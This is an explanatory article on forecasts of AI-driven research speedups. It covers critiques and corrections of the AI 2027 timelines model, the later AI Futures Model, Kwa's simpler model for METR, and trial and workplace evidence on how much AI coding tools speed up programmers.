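The formula gave a factor of about 0.6 for 2022, where 1 is the pace of 2024. By titotal's calculation, AI progress in 2025 would then have been 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic had guessed that AI was speeding up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. He and Lifland had set the starting value to about 1.1 to match this guess, but the formula still did not give 1 for 2022. According to titotal, it would give 1 for 2022 and 1.1 for 2025 only if the speedup at the Superhuman Coder were as low as 1.17.

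The figure of 1.17 was titotal's evidence that the formula was wrong, and nobody in the dispute proposed it as a serious estimate of a Superhuman Coder's effect. The formula leaves out staff and budgets, though the forecasters could answer that research was slower in 2022 partly because companies had less of both. The formula also assumes steady percentage growth, with no point at which AI begins to help.

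The flaw affects the forecast as well as the past. Suppose the same kind of growth applies only to the part of the speedup above 1, which rises from 0.1 to 4. The speedup then never falls below 1, however far back the formula runs, and its halfway value is 1.6 instead of 2.3. The wait falls to 72% of its original length instead of 61%, so a wait that was originally five years ends about six months later than under the published formula, even though both formulas start and end at the same speedups. AI Futures Project later corrected its interpolation.

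The critique also objected to how the speedup combines with the time-horizon curves. With the speedup applied, even the curve that Lifland and Jurkovic labelled "exponential" grows faster than an exponential. The steeper curve already accelerates without the speedup, which then accelerates it further, and in titotal's plots its median version doesn't match METR's past measurements at all. Even a good fit would not have shown that the forecast was right, because different curves can fit only 11 data points equally well and then diverge by years.

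Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes and agreed that a graph they had circulated did not represent a typical run of their model. They also agreed to explain that the "exponential" case speeds up when AI helps with research. Lifland did not answer the backward test of the intermediate speedups. He said they had not examined the argument closely, since it mostly concerned the older version, and that the size of the effect seemed intuitively reasonable.

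More broadly, he argued that a forecast should include every factor that matters, even those without good data, and that theirs was still the least bad model available. He first wrote that the critique would not move their median significantly, then amended this to say that the resulting changes plausibly might. A longer reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, came out while they were preparing a new model. It again rejected most of the criticisms but conceded a few mistakes.

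### Can unautomated tasks hold everything back?

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects to the assumed speedups themselves. According to Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that nobody speeds up limit the gain from speeding up the rest. Besides coding and experiments, AI research includes collecting data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and many other activities. If AI helps little with even a few of these activities, they will soon take up most of the time. A 2,000-fold speedup would require AI to accelerate nearly all of them.

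Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the argument. They replied that a task's current share of researchers' time does not limit how much AI can speed up research, because AI can also make the work more valuable. Suppose running experiments takes half of that time and AI can't make it faster. Research could still go more than twice as fast if AI chose much better experiments, since researchers would learn more from each one.

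This answer works better for the later milestones than for the earlier ones. The essay points out that choosing good experiments is an advanced skill, which AI will probably acquire well after it can code. Better experiment choices could therefore do little to make up for slow tasks while AI is good at coding but not much else. The essay also disputes treating research as experiment quality multiplied by experiment speed, because some other research activities may be hard to work around.

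In the discussion that followed, Ryan Greenblatt argued that the objection was based on a misreading of the milestones. He read each one as requiring AI to be good enough at whatever task would otherwise hold it back. A Superhuman AI Researcher must outperform human researchers even at the tasks AI is worst at, so by definition none of their work is left for people to do. One of the AI 2027 authors agreed and said the forecast already accounted for the bottlenecks.

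The critic accepted the correction in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, withdrawing the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reaches each milestone. But a milestone that requires AI to be good at everything relevant is harder to reach, and the follow-up suggests that it may take longer. The critic also still doubts that speedups of 25 times or more are possible with roughly fixed supplies of computing power and data.

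Greenblatt's point doesn't remove that doubt, because AI that can do every research task still has to wait for chips. One commenter who rejected the Amdahl argument thought the real issue was limits on computing power. The same commenter thought AI 2027's speedups were too high, but also that its estimates of how long the work would take people without AI were somewhat too long. These two errors would partly cancel out.

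Before the Superhuman Coder, no such definition rules out bottlenecks. AI may be excellent at writing code but still poor at judging results or planning a long project, and people have to do whatever it can't. The speedup could then stay close to 1.1 for much longer than the formula allows, which would delay the Superhuman Coder even if the speedup still eventually reached 5.

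## Why did a lower speedup push forecasts back in 2025?

On 31 December 2025, AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model, which replaced the timelines model behind AI 2027. With Lifland's median estimate for every input, the Superhuman Coder arrives in January 2027 in the old model and in December 2031 in the new one. About two of those five years come from partial automation speeding up AI research less in the new model. The forecasters corrected two mistakes in the old model. They also calculated how the speedup would rise on the way to the Superhuman Coder from the share of coding that AI can do, instead of guessing it. Measurements of how much AI was helping real researchers had little to do with the change.

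### Where the five years went

The five-year shift is measured from January 2027, although the old model's published median was August 2027. That median is the middle of many simulations, some of which assume that the time horizon doubles at a constant rate. January 2027 comes from a single run with every input at its median and the steeper time-horizon curve. AI Futures Project used that run for the comparison because Lifland's median settings in the new model also give a steepening curve. With the constant-rate curve, the old model gives September 2028, which makes the shift three and a quarter years. The published breakdown covers only the five-year shift.

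| Change in the model | Delay to the Superhuman Coder |
|---|---|
| Partial automation speeds up research less | About 2 years |
| New estimates for other inputs, mostly about time horizons | About 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Experiment compute added as an input to research | About 1 year |

The figures are rounded, and the changes affect one another. For example, if computing power grows more slowly, the AI systems that would speed up research also arrive later. A forecaster who made the same four changes in a different order could attribute a somewhat different share of the total shift to each.

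The medians of the full distributions are five years apart, about the same gap as between the single runs. Under the new model, the Superhuman Coder has only a 9% chance of arriving before the old model's median date.

### Calculating the speedup from coding tasks

The new model has no interpolation formula. It works out the speedup at each moment in several steps.

The first step uses an S-shaped curve to convert effective compute into the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The next step combines human and AI work on all those tasks using a CES function, the type Davidson used. According to Thomas Kwa's note for METR, the function's substitution parameter is −2, compared with Davidson's −0.5, so extra work on automated tasks makes up for very little of a shortage of work on the others.

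The model then treats adding programmers as less effective than speeding them up, because a hundred programmers working side by side duplicate and wait for each other's work, and so achieve less than one programmer working a hundred times as fast. Kokotajlo explains in a footnote to the announcement that the model roughly takes the square root of the increase in parallel coding labour, so a hundredfold increase is worth about as much as making the existing programmers ten times as fast.

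The table shows what these two steps imply. The lower figures apply if AI only keeps pace with people on its share of the tasks, and the higher figures apply if AI labour is unlimited.

| Share of coding tasks AI does | Increase in parallel coding labour | Equivalent increase in programmers' speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 to 2.8 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| 75% | 4 to 8 times | 2 to 2.8 times |
| 90% | 10 to 32 times | 3.2 to 5.6 times |
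| 99% | 100 to 1,000 times | 10 to 32 times |

Faster programmers still need chips to run their experiments. A second CES function, with a parameter of about −0.15, combines coding labour with experiment compute, so the research speedup is lower than the values in the last column. The model then multiplies the result by "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. AI systems contribute little taste until they approach the level of human researchers. With Kokotajlo's settings, AI makes programmers ten times as fast in May 2030 and matches the company's median researcher in taste at about the same time.

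The old formula assumed a much larger speedup early on. With Lifland's speedup of 8.5 at the Superhuman Coder, research was going about three times as fast when AI was halfway there. In the new model, AI would have to do roughly 78% to 89% of coding tasks to make programmers three times as fast, before counting any time lost waiting for chips, so most of the wait passes at a low speedup.

### What the bug was

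AI Futures Project put about half of the drop in these intermediate speedups down to a bug in the old code. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* explains it. The code applied steady percentage growth to the whole speedup, but Lifland had meant it to apply only to the gain, the part above 1. In the symbols of the published formula, the one he intended is:

$$m(p)=1+(m_0-1)\left(\frac{m_1-1}{m_0-1}\right)^{p}$$

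With *m*₀ = 1.1 and *m*₁ = 8.5, the intended formula gives a speedup of 1.87 at the halfway point, but the published code gave 3.06. The intended formula follows Lifland's reasoning that any doubling of the gain is about equally hard, so going from 10% faster to 20% faster takes about as much progress as going from 100% faster to 200% faster.

The bug also explains why titotal's backward test produced speedups below 1 for past years. After the correction, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the formula with the average of six people's guesses about how much earlier AI models had sped up research. The average rose from 1 for GPT-2 to 1.09 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the corrected formula roughly fitted it. This comparison checks consistency more than it tests the formula against data, since Lifland and Kokotajlo were among the six.

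Fixing the bug alone moved the old model's median nine months later. The other half of the drop in intermediate speedups occurred because the formula Lifland had intended gave higher speedups before the Superhuman Coder than the new model calculates.

The announcement doesn't divide the two-year delay between lower intermediate speedups and diminishing returns, but the repairs to the old model allow a rough estimate. Diminishing returns added 13 months to that model's median in the May 2025 revision, and fixing the bug added nine. Suppose the deliberate half of the drop in speedups also added about nine months. The total would then be 31 months. This is somewhat more than two years, as expected, because the delays overlap and come from full simulations instead of a single run. On these figures, diminishing returns account for a little over 40% of the weaker effect, and the bug for a little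 under 30%.

Much of the shift didn't depend on the new model's structure. Corrections to the old model moved its median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered its probability of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, prompted these corrections, except for a few that the forecasters made themselves.

### Why a lasting speedup gives a limited gain

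In its old model, AI Futures Project implicitly assumed that software never gets harder to improve, so a lasting twofold speedup would permanently double software's growth rate. It wrote that it had not realised it was making this assumption.

Davidson's growth equation, which includes what the assumption leaves out, makes software efficiency *S* proportional to all the research done so far, *R*, raised to the power *r*.

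Suppose that without AI the total *R* grows at a steady rate *g*. From today, AI multiplies each year's research by *m*. It can't multiply the research that people have already done, so after a time *t* the total is 1 + *m*(e^{gt} − 1) times its present size, compared with e^{gt} times without AI. The advantage in software efficiency is:

$$\frac{S_{\text{with AI}}}{S_{\text{without AI}}}=\left(\frac{1+m(e^{gt}-1)}{e^{gt}}\right)^{r}\rightarrow m^{r}$$

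Over time, existing research becomes a negligible share of the total, and the ratio approaches *m* to the power *r*. If *m* = 2 and *r* = 1, the limit is 2, so a permanent speedup eventually adds only one extra doubling of software efficiency.

In the imaginary laboratory, software doubles twice a year without AI. The table shows how many times software doubles after AI permanently doubles the laboratory's research, again with *r* = 1.

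| Time since AI began to help | Without AI | With AI, old model | With AI and diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 1 year | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 2 years | 4 | 8 | 4.95 |
| 5 years | 10 | 20 | 11 |

At first, software improves twice as fast. A year later, it is improving only about 14% faster than it would have been at that date without AI, because the laboratory has used up the easier improvements sooner. The laboratory stays six months ahead of where it would have been without AI.

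The research speedup is still 2 at the end of the five years, even though the growth rate has returned almost to normal. This is possible because the speedup is defined by comparing the laboratory with a copy that has the same software but no AI, and that copy would now progress at half the laboratory's pace. Faster growth can be sustained only if the speedup keeps rising.

How much this matters depends on *r*. Figures in a footnote to the December announcement imply that *r* is about 3.2 in the new model at its median settings, if research effort includes experiments as well as labour. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6, though its estimate is for cognitive work and adjusts for compute bottlenecks and for AI getting smarter. An *r* of 1 is therefore a simple illustration towards the pessimistic end.

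The laboratory from the earlier calculations needed 20 doublings of effective compute, and its speedup rose from 1 to 5 along the way. The next table adds diminishing returns to that calculation. In every case, research by people alone grows fast enough to keep software doubling twice a year.

| Assumption | Time to the threshold | Time saved by AI |
|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 60 months | None |
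| AI's help without diminishing returns | 33 months | 27 months |
| AI's help, *r* = 3.2 | About 45 months | About 15 months |
| AI's help, *r* = 1 | About 54 months | About 6 months |

The final speedup is 5 in all three cases with AI. Even with the new model's more favorable *r*, diminishing returns cut the time AI saves by nearly half. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every value of the speedup and still disagree about the date by a year or more.

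### Does experiment compute belong to the speedup?

The breakdown lists two of the five years under the weaker effect of automation and one year separately under experiment compute. Counting that year toward the speedup would raise the speedup's share from two years to three.

A shortage of chips reduces how much AI labour can speed up research. A model with labour as its only input leaves out this effect, unless the forecaster has already lowered the speedup to allow for it.

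Kokotajlo and Lifland's speedup of 5 for the Superhuman Coder already allowed for time spent waiting for experiments. In the new model, chips limit how much AI helps before the Superhuman Coder, which also lowers the intermediate speedups. The two-year item already covers that reduction, so counting the separate year as well risks counting the same bottleneck twice.

Slower growth in computing power also slows software progress when people do all the work, because researchers can run fewer additional experiments each year. The part of the year's delay that this causes would remain even if the model had no research speedup. AI Futures Project doesn't report how large that part is.

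The better supported estimate is that the lower speedup caused two years of the shift (40%), and three years (60%) is an upper limit.

### How much new evidence mattered

AI Futures Project said that improvements to its modelling had changed its forecasters' views more than the new evidence they had seen since April. The breakdown is consistent with this. The only part of the shift that clearly comes from new data is 0.6 of the one year attributed to other inputs. That part arose because the time horizon at 80% success had lengthened more slowly than Lifland's old median settings predicted. Even this may overstate the slowdown, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had just done well on the 50% horizon, which the comparison leaves out.

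The breakdown doesn't include trials of AI tools with real programmers. The announcement cites one such trial, by METR, only in a footnote. That trial found that people systematically overestimate how much AI helps them, while in a survey cited next to it, researchers at Anthropic claimed productivity gains of more than 100%. AI Futures Project used the two sources to illustrate how unclear the real speedup was, but still thought it was probably above zero and would increase.

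A trial seems to have affected one forecaster's own view. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), he attributes the change to corrections to the timelines model "and downlift". He doesn't explain the word, but it is the opposite of uplift, so he was probably referring to METR's trial, which came out that month and found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. He doesn't say how much of the two-year shift it caused.

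The trial may therefore have contributed to a personal forecast made five months before the new model came out. But the published account contains no evidence that the trial caused the move from January 2027 to December 2031.

### The model's dates and the forecasters' dates

Lifland and Kokotajlo each choose their own settings for the model and then adjust the result. Their personal medians moved by less than the five-year difference between the models.

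| Forecast | April 2025 | January 2026 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with Lifland's median settings, Superhuman Coder | January 2027 | December 2031 | About 5 years |
| Lifland's own median, AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's own median, AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |

AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a later milestone than the Superhuman Coder. Where a forecast named only a year, the last column shows the middle of that year, following Lifland and colleagues.

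Lifland's own forecast needed less revision because he had never fully trusted the old model. In April 2025, when its two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the Superhuman Coder, his median was 2030. He had added time for whatever the model might be missing, and he later wrote that the longer estimate looked more accurate. With the new model, he again put the coding milestone later than the model did, but he moved its AGI date a year and a half earlier. He thought the model made progress after the coding milestone too slow because it leaves out AI's help with chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

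Kokotajlo's settings give earlier dates. When a reader commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement described the change as one from 2027 to 2031, he replied that for him it was more like 2027 to 2029. He felt intuitively that full automation of coding could not be more than five years away, but he mostly followed the model because he thought his intuition was more likely to be wrong.

Much of his shift also came before the model's release. His AGI median had reached the end of 2029 by August 2025 and "around 2030" by November, when he wrote that events seemed to be going somewhat slower than in AI 2027. The model's release accounts for at most about half a year of his two-and-a-half-year shift. Lifland's largest later change, however, from 2033 to 2035 in November, came from the new model's intermediate results.

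Several newspapers mixed these figures up. According to Lifland and colleagues, *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and others compared 2027, which the forecasters had considered the single most likely year, with the new model's output at median settings. Comparing medians would have shown a smaller change. They also attributed the date on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the website used Lifland's settings by default. AI Futures Project has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default.

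### A simpler model with a similar date

Kwa built his model for METR in February 2026 partly because he found the AI Futures Model too complicated. It has 33 parameters, and his has eight. He also objected to how strongly its dates depend on time horizons. One parameter sets how much less effective compute each doubling of the horizon takes than the one before. Kwa reported that changing it could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, a range ten times as large as the two-year shift that the speedup accounted for in the December revision.

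Forecasters have little evidence to narrow that range. Lifland's median estimate is that each doubling is 8% easier than the last, based on arguments about long projects and his own coding experience. Kokotajlo was also unsure what horizon an Automated Coder would need, and asked whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. Partly for this reason, Lifland and colleagues added coding uplift as an alternative anchor in August 2026.

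Kwa's model doesn't use time horizons. It assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026. Kwa also made three assumptions that should delay automation: the growth of AI's abilities doesn't speed up by itself, AI never automates the last fraction of research, and extra work on automated tasks can't replace work on the remaining ones. The model's median forecast is still that AI will automate 99% of AI research in 2032, though the note gives the median as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another.

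The assumption about substitution keeps the speedup low, which seems like it should push the date much further back. In Kwa's equations, the research speedup is the labour uplift, 1/(1 − *f*), raised to the power α, and α is about 0.21 at the middle of his ranges.

| Share of research tasks automated | Research labour uplift | Research speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 100 | 2.6 |

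With these values, AI speeds up research less than threefold even when people do only 1% of the tasks. The date is early mainly because Kwa starts from fast growth in effective compute. Computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and software efficiency fivefold, which together make 13-fold a year. Effective compute has to grow about two-million-fold to raise automation from 37.5%, the middle of his range for January 2026, to 99%. At a constant 13-fold a year, that would take until the autumn of 2031.

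Kwa's median is later than this because improvements get harder to find and because he expects growth in staff and computing power to slow around the end of the decade. AI's help offsets only part of that slowdown. His result therefore shows that someone who expects present trends to last a few more years can assume a small speedup and still forecast a date in the early 2030s. It doesn't show that a large speedup is compatible with strict bottlenecks.

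Kwa's agreement with the December model is also less independent than it appears, because he based his model on that one and his schedule for computing power after 2030 approximates the same forecast. The milestones differ too, since automating 99% of all AI research includes automating the choice of experiments, while a Superhuman Coder only has to code. Kwa also assumes that labour and computing power can replace each other more easily than in the AI Futures Model. This favours an earlier date, because more computing power can then always speed up research, however scarce labour is.

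Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and described its inputs as educated guesses. Setting the rate at which research gets harder near the top of its range gave a median of 2034. He thought 99% automation would come after 2036 only if AI was also slow to take over more tasks as it improved. He would have liked to test the model on earlier years, but AI had automated so little research before 2025 that there was almost nothing to test it on.

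## What did trials and workplace records of developers find?

Researchers have measured the coding uplift far more often than the research speedup, because programmers leave records of what they finish and how long they take. In early 2025, METR's first randomized trial found that experienced programmers took about 19% longer when they used AI tools. Studies of later tools mostly found gains, ranging from a few percent in METR's follow-up trial to nearly three times as much coding activity in records from GitHub, where many programmers store and share code. Much of this range comes from differences in what the researchers counted, and none of the studies measured the pace of research at a frontier AI company.

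### Early trials of code completion

GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, was the first widely used assistant and became generally available in June 2022. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises the early trials. Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a simple web server and found that Copilot made them about 56% more productive. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers, Cui and colleagues found that AI increased the number of tasks completed by 26%, with larger gains for less experienced people. Related work by Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review. Access to Copilot raised the weekly number by 13% to 22% at Microsoft and by about 8% at Accenture.

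In the summer of 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google software engineers a complex task like those they do at work (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). Three AI features shortened the time they needed by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. Google does frontier AI research, but this trial used one assigned programming task and tools that companies have since replaced.

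In early trials that assigned developers a task, the task may suit AI unusually well. A basic web server does, because the training data contain many similar programs. Other early trials counted finished work, which avoids this problem, but AI can inflate the counts if it leads people to write longer code or split one change into several.

### The trial that found a slowdown

METR designed its first trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), to avoid both weaknesses. It recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

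Each participant listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the participant could use AI for each task. Because participants listed the tasks before the toss, access to AI could not affect how they defined them. Each participant worked under both conditions, which kept differences in skill from distorting the comparison. Participants completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it, averaging about two hours per task.

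When random assignment allowed AI, participants could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They typically recorded their screens, and they reported their own hours, including time spent on changes reviewers requested.

Becker and colleagues measured the effect as a percentage change in time:

$$S=\frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}}-1$$

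Jobs took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The simple averages differed by 34%, but random assignment happened to put slightly harder jobs in the AI group. The 19% estimate corrects for this using the participants' advance estimates of difficulty. It corresponds to a coding uplift of 1/1.19, or about 0.84.

### Feeling faster while going slower

Before the trial, the participants expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they thought it had cut their time by 20%, which would be an uplift of 1.25. Outside experts were further off. The 34 economists predicted a cut of 39%, and the 54 machine learning specialists predicted 38%.

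The participants' time forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long jobs from short ones, but they misjudged the effect of AI. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the study, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the trial does not fully explain why.

In the screen recordings, participants using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting for answers and checking them. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and easier work may feel faster. But Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that a preference for easier work caused the slowdown.

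This gap between perceived and measured speed weakens any estimate that relies on people's judgement, including surveys of AI company staff. METR later surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answers put the gain in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times. METR considers such surveys flawed, partly because respondents struggle with complex quantitative questions, but still useful alongside other evidence.

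### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- Participants expected too much of AI, which may have led them to use it where it did not help.
- They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the jobs they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex, and participants reported that AI did worse in such surroundings.
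- AI was unreliable. Participants accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.
- AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects that experienced contributors had.

The evidence was against six other causes, including cheating, outdated models and an unfamiliar code editor, and was mixed or unclear for the remaining ten. For example, participants wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, which might mean that their tasks had grown, but those who reported such growth were slowed less than the others. Becker and colleagues warned that the trial was too small to test so many explanations reliably.

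Engineers at a frontier laboratory may also know their code well and have a lot of unwritten knowledge. If so, AI could slow them down too, and they might not notice. But researchers also write new code for new experiments, and Becker and colleagues thought AI might speed up small new projects substantially. They also expected more reliable systems to speed up even the experienced programmers they had studied. The trial is therefore good evidence about one kind of work in early 2025, but forecasters in 2026 can't use its result as an estimate of the current speedup.

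### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR started a second trial in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they no longer trusted its design. The trial covered 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR again chose at random which tasks developers could do with AI, but now paid them only $50 an hour. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can write and test code across a whole project.

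The table converts METR's results from changes in time into coding uplifts.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Coding uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

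AI Futures Project interprets the follow-up as showing an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as a rough lower bound on how much AI is helping. Both follow-up intervals include no effect and a slight slowdown. The change among the returning developers looks large, but only ten of the original 16 returned.

METR thinks the true uplift was probably higher than measured because the developers and tasks that would have benefited most were missing. More developers now refused to do half of their work without AI, even for pay, so those who expected the most from AI stayed out. The lower pay probably made this worse. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

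Leaving a single task out of a trial can greatly lower the measured uplift. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each by hand, and AI shortens each by 4%. The tenth takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten would take 38 hours by hand and a little over 19 with AI, an uplift of nearly 2. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured uplift is 1.04.

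The estimate also depends on how researchers average the results. METR's first trial used a regression on the logarithm of time, which measures proportional changes and doesn't give long tasks extra weight. That method would give about 1.3 for the example even if the developer submitted all ten tasks.

Similar selection may have affected the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. Large, open-ended new projects were also left out because they were hard to describe as well-defined tasks, although AI might have helped more with those.

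The follow-up had other problems. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do by hand, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, working by hand would look faster than it was. People who ran several agents also found it hard to record their time, because they worked on something else while the agents ran.

It is unclear how much these problems lowered the estimate. METR thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the bias. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) starts from an overall speedup of about 6% and gets about 20% under assumptions that deliberately favour high speedups for both the missing tasks and the missing developers. That is still far below a doubling, although nobody can check assumptions about tasks that developers never submitted.

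METR calls its estimate a likely lower bound on the true effect because heavy AI users stayed out of the trial, but chance variation in a sample of this size could still have made the estimate too high. The absence of heavy users matters particularly for AI laboratories, whose staff are more likely to resemble them than the trial's participants.

As one remedy, METR considered having each developer use AI for every task or for none. Developers could then no longer keep particular tasks out of the random assignment, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

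### What transcripts of coding agents add

Transcripts of coding-agent sessions include the work that developers kept out of METR's trial. METR (2026) tested this source on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced that January. For each task, METR divided the time it would have taken without AI by the time people actually spent on it. Each person's average ratio fell between about 1.5 and 13.

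METR estimated both the time with AI and the time without it. For time with AI, it counted the ten-minute periods in which a person typed at least one message. For time without AI, a language model read a condensed transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. METR checked the model's estimates against only 34 human estimates. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and were more often too high than too low.

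METR considers the results a soft upper limit on how much more productive these people were, partly because transcripts leave out everything people did without the agent. For example, someone who codes four times as fast with the agent for half the day and works at normal speed for the other half is 2.5 times as productive overall.

Time savings also look larger than the gain in value when they include "Cadillac tasks", which people would not have done without AI. One staff member looked back at eight pull requests and judged that about three and a half were of this kind. Those accounted for nearly half of the time that all eight would have taken by hand. For the same reason, Epoch AI treats its estimates of the effort behind code that engineers write with Codex as an upper limit.

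Several METR staff also estimated their own time savings for a few days. Every self-estimate was below the central estimate from the transcripts, whereas participants in the 2025 trial had overestimated how much AI helped them. Nobody measured how long the same tasks took without AI, so this doesn't show that people had become better judges.

The person with the highest time savings ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one at a time. METR's trials measured tasks separately and could miss what people gain by working on several at once, but the extra tasks may be less valuable.

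METR's staff study AI systems, so their work is more like an AI laboratory's than maintaining old open-source projects is. But the transcripts cover only seven people in one month, and the method doesn't measure how many useful experiments they completed. The transcripts overrepresent tasks that suit AI, while the follow-up trial lost some of those tasks. The true uplift for a single group might well lie between the two kinds of estimate, but the two studies covered different groups.

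### A company that set out to double its output

Workplace records cover far more people than the trials and follow them through their ordinary work, but researchers have to choose a measure of output. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 markers of productivity or related outcomes in the research on AI coding assistants, while a typical study used five. They concluded that the assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support any simple claim that holds everywhere.

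In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and later Claude Code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

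The factor of 2.09 includes everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change among developers whose use of AI did not change in those months. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and this version is "staggered" because people adopt the tool at different times. The estimate depends heavily on the details.

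| Method | Pull requests compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| April 2026 compared with early 2025, for all causes | 2.09 times |
| Each developer before and after adoption, at April 2026 levels of use | 1.72 times |
| The same, with a correction for each calendar month | 1.46 times |
| One average step at adoption, with the monthly correction | 1.22 times |
| Compared only with people who had not yet adopted AI | 1.14 to 1.18 times |

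He and colleagues prefer the estimate of 1.46, in which output rises by about 12% when a developer starts using AI and then keeps rising as the developer uses it more. The lowest estimates are not statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues think those estimates are too low because they treat the steep rise of early 2026 as a general trend at the company, when much of it was due to AI. But 1.46 could be too high, because developers chose how much to use AI, and a productive month can lead to heavy use as well as result from it. The same problem affects a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers that He and colleagues cite, which found about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when an engineer used AI most.

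A public target also gives people a reason to inflate the number of pull requests. He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, whereas splitting work into more pull requests would have made it smaller. New features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the increase. These checks don't measure the value of the extra code.

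With the additional code, pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden loss of quality, although this measure can miss slower damage.

Like an AI laboratory, the company encouraged staff to experiment and gave them unlimited access to strong tools. He and colleagues consider its gains closer to an upper limit for the industry than to an average, though that limit may not apply to a laboratory with stronger models of its own. The increase was 44% in repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A laboratory with mostly new code might therefore gain more than this company did. But pull requests don't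 measure whether an experiment was worth running or how long it waited for chips.

### More code, few extra releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked developers' gains from AI, from lines of code to finished software. They combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers. Because nearly everyone might have been using some AI tool by then, they matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier.

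They studied three generations of tools. The first is autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types. The second is an agent that works alongside the programmer, and the third is an agent that works alone until it finishes a task. The table shows output after developers had adopted all three. A commit is a set of related changes that a programmer saves together, and a release is a version of the software packaged for people to use.

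| Output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
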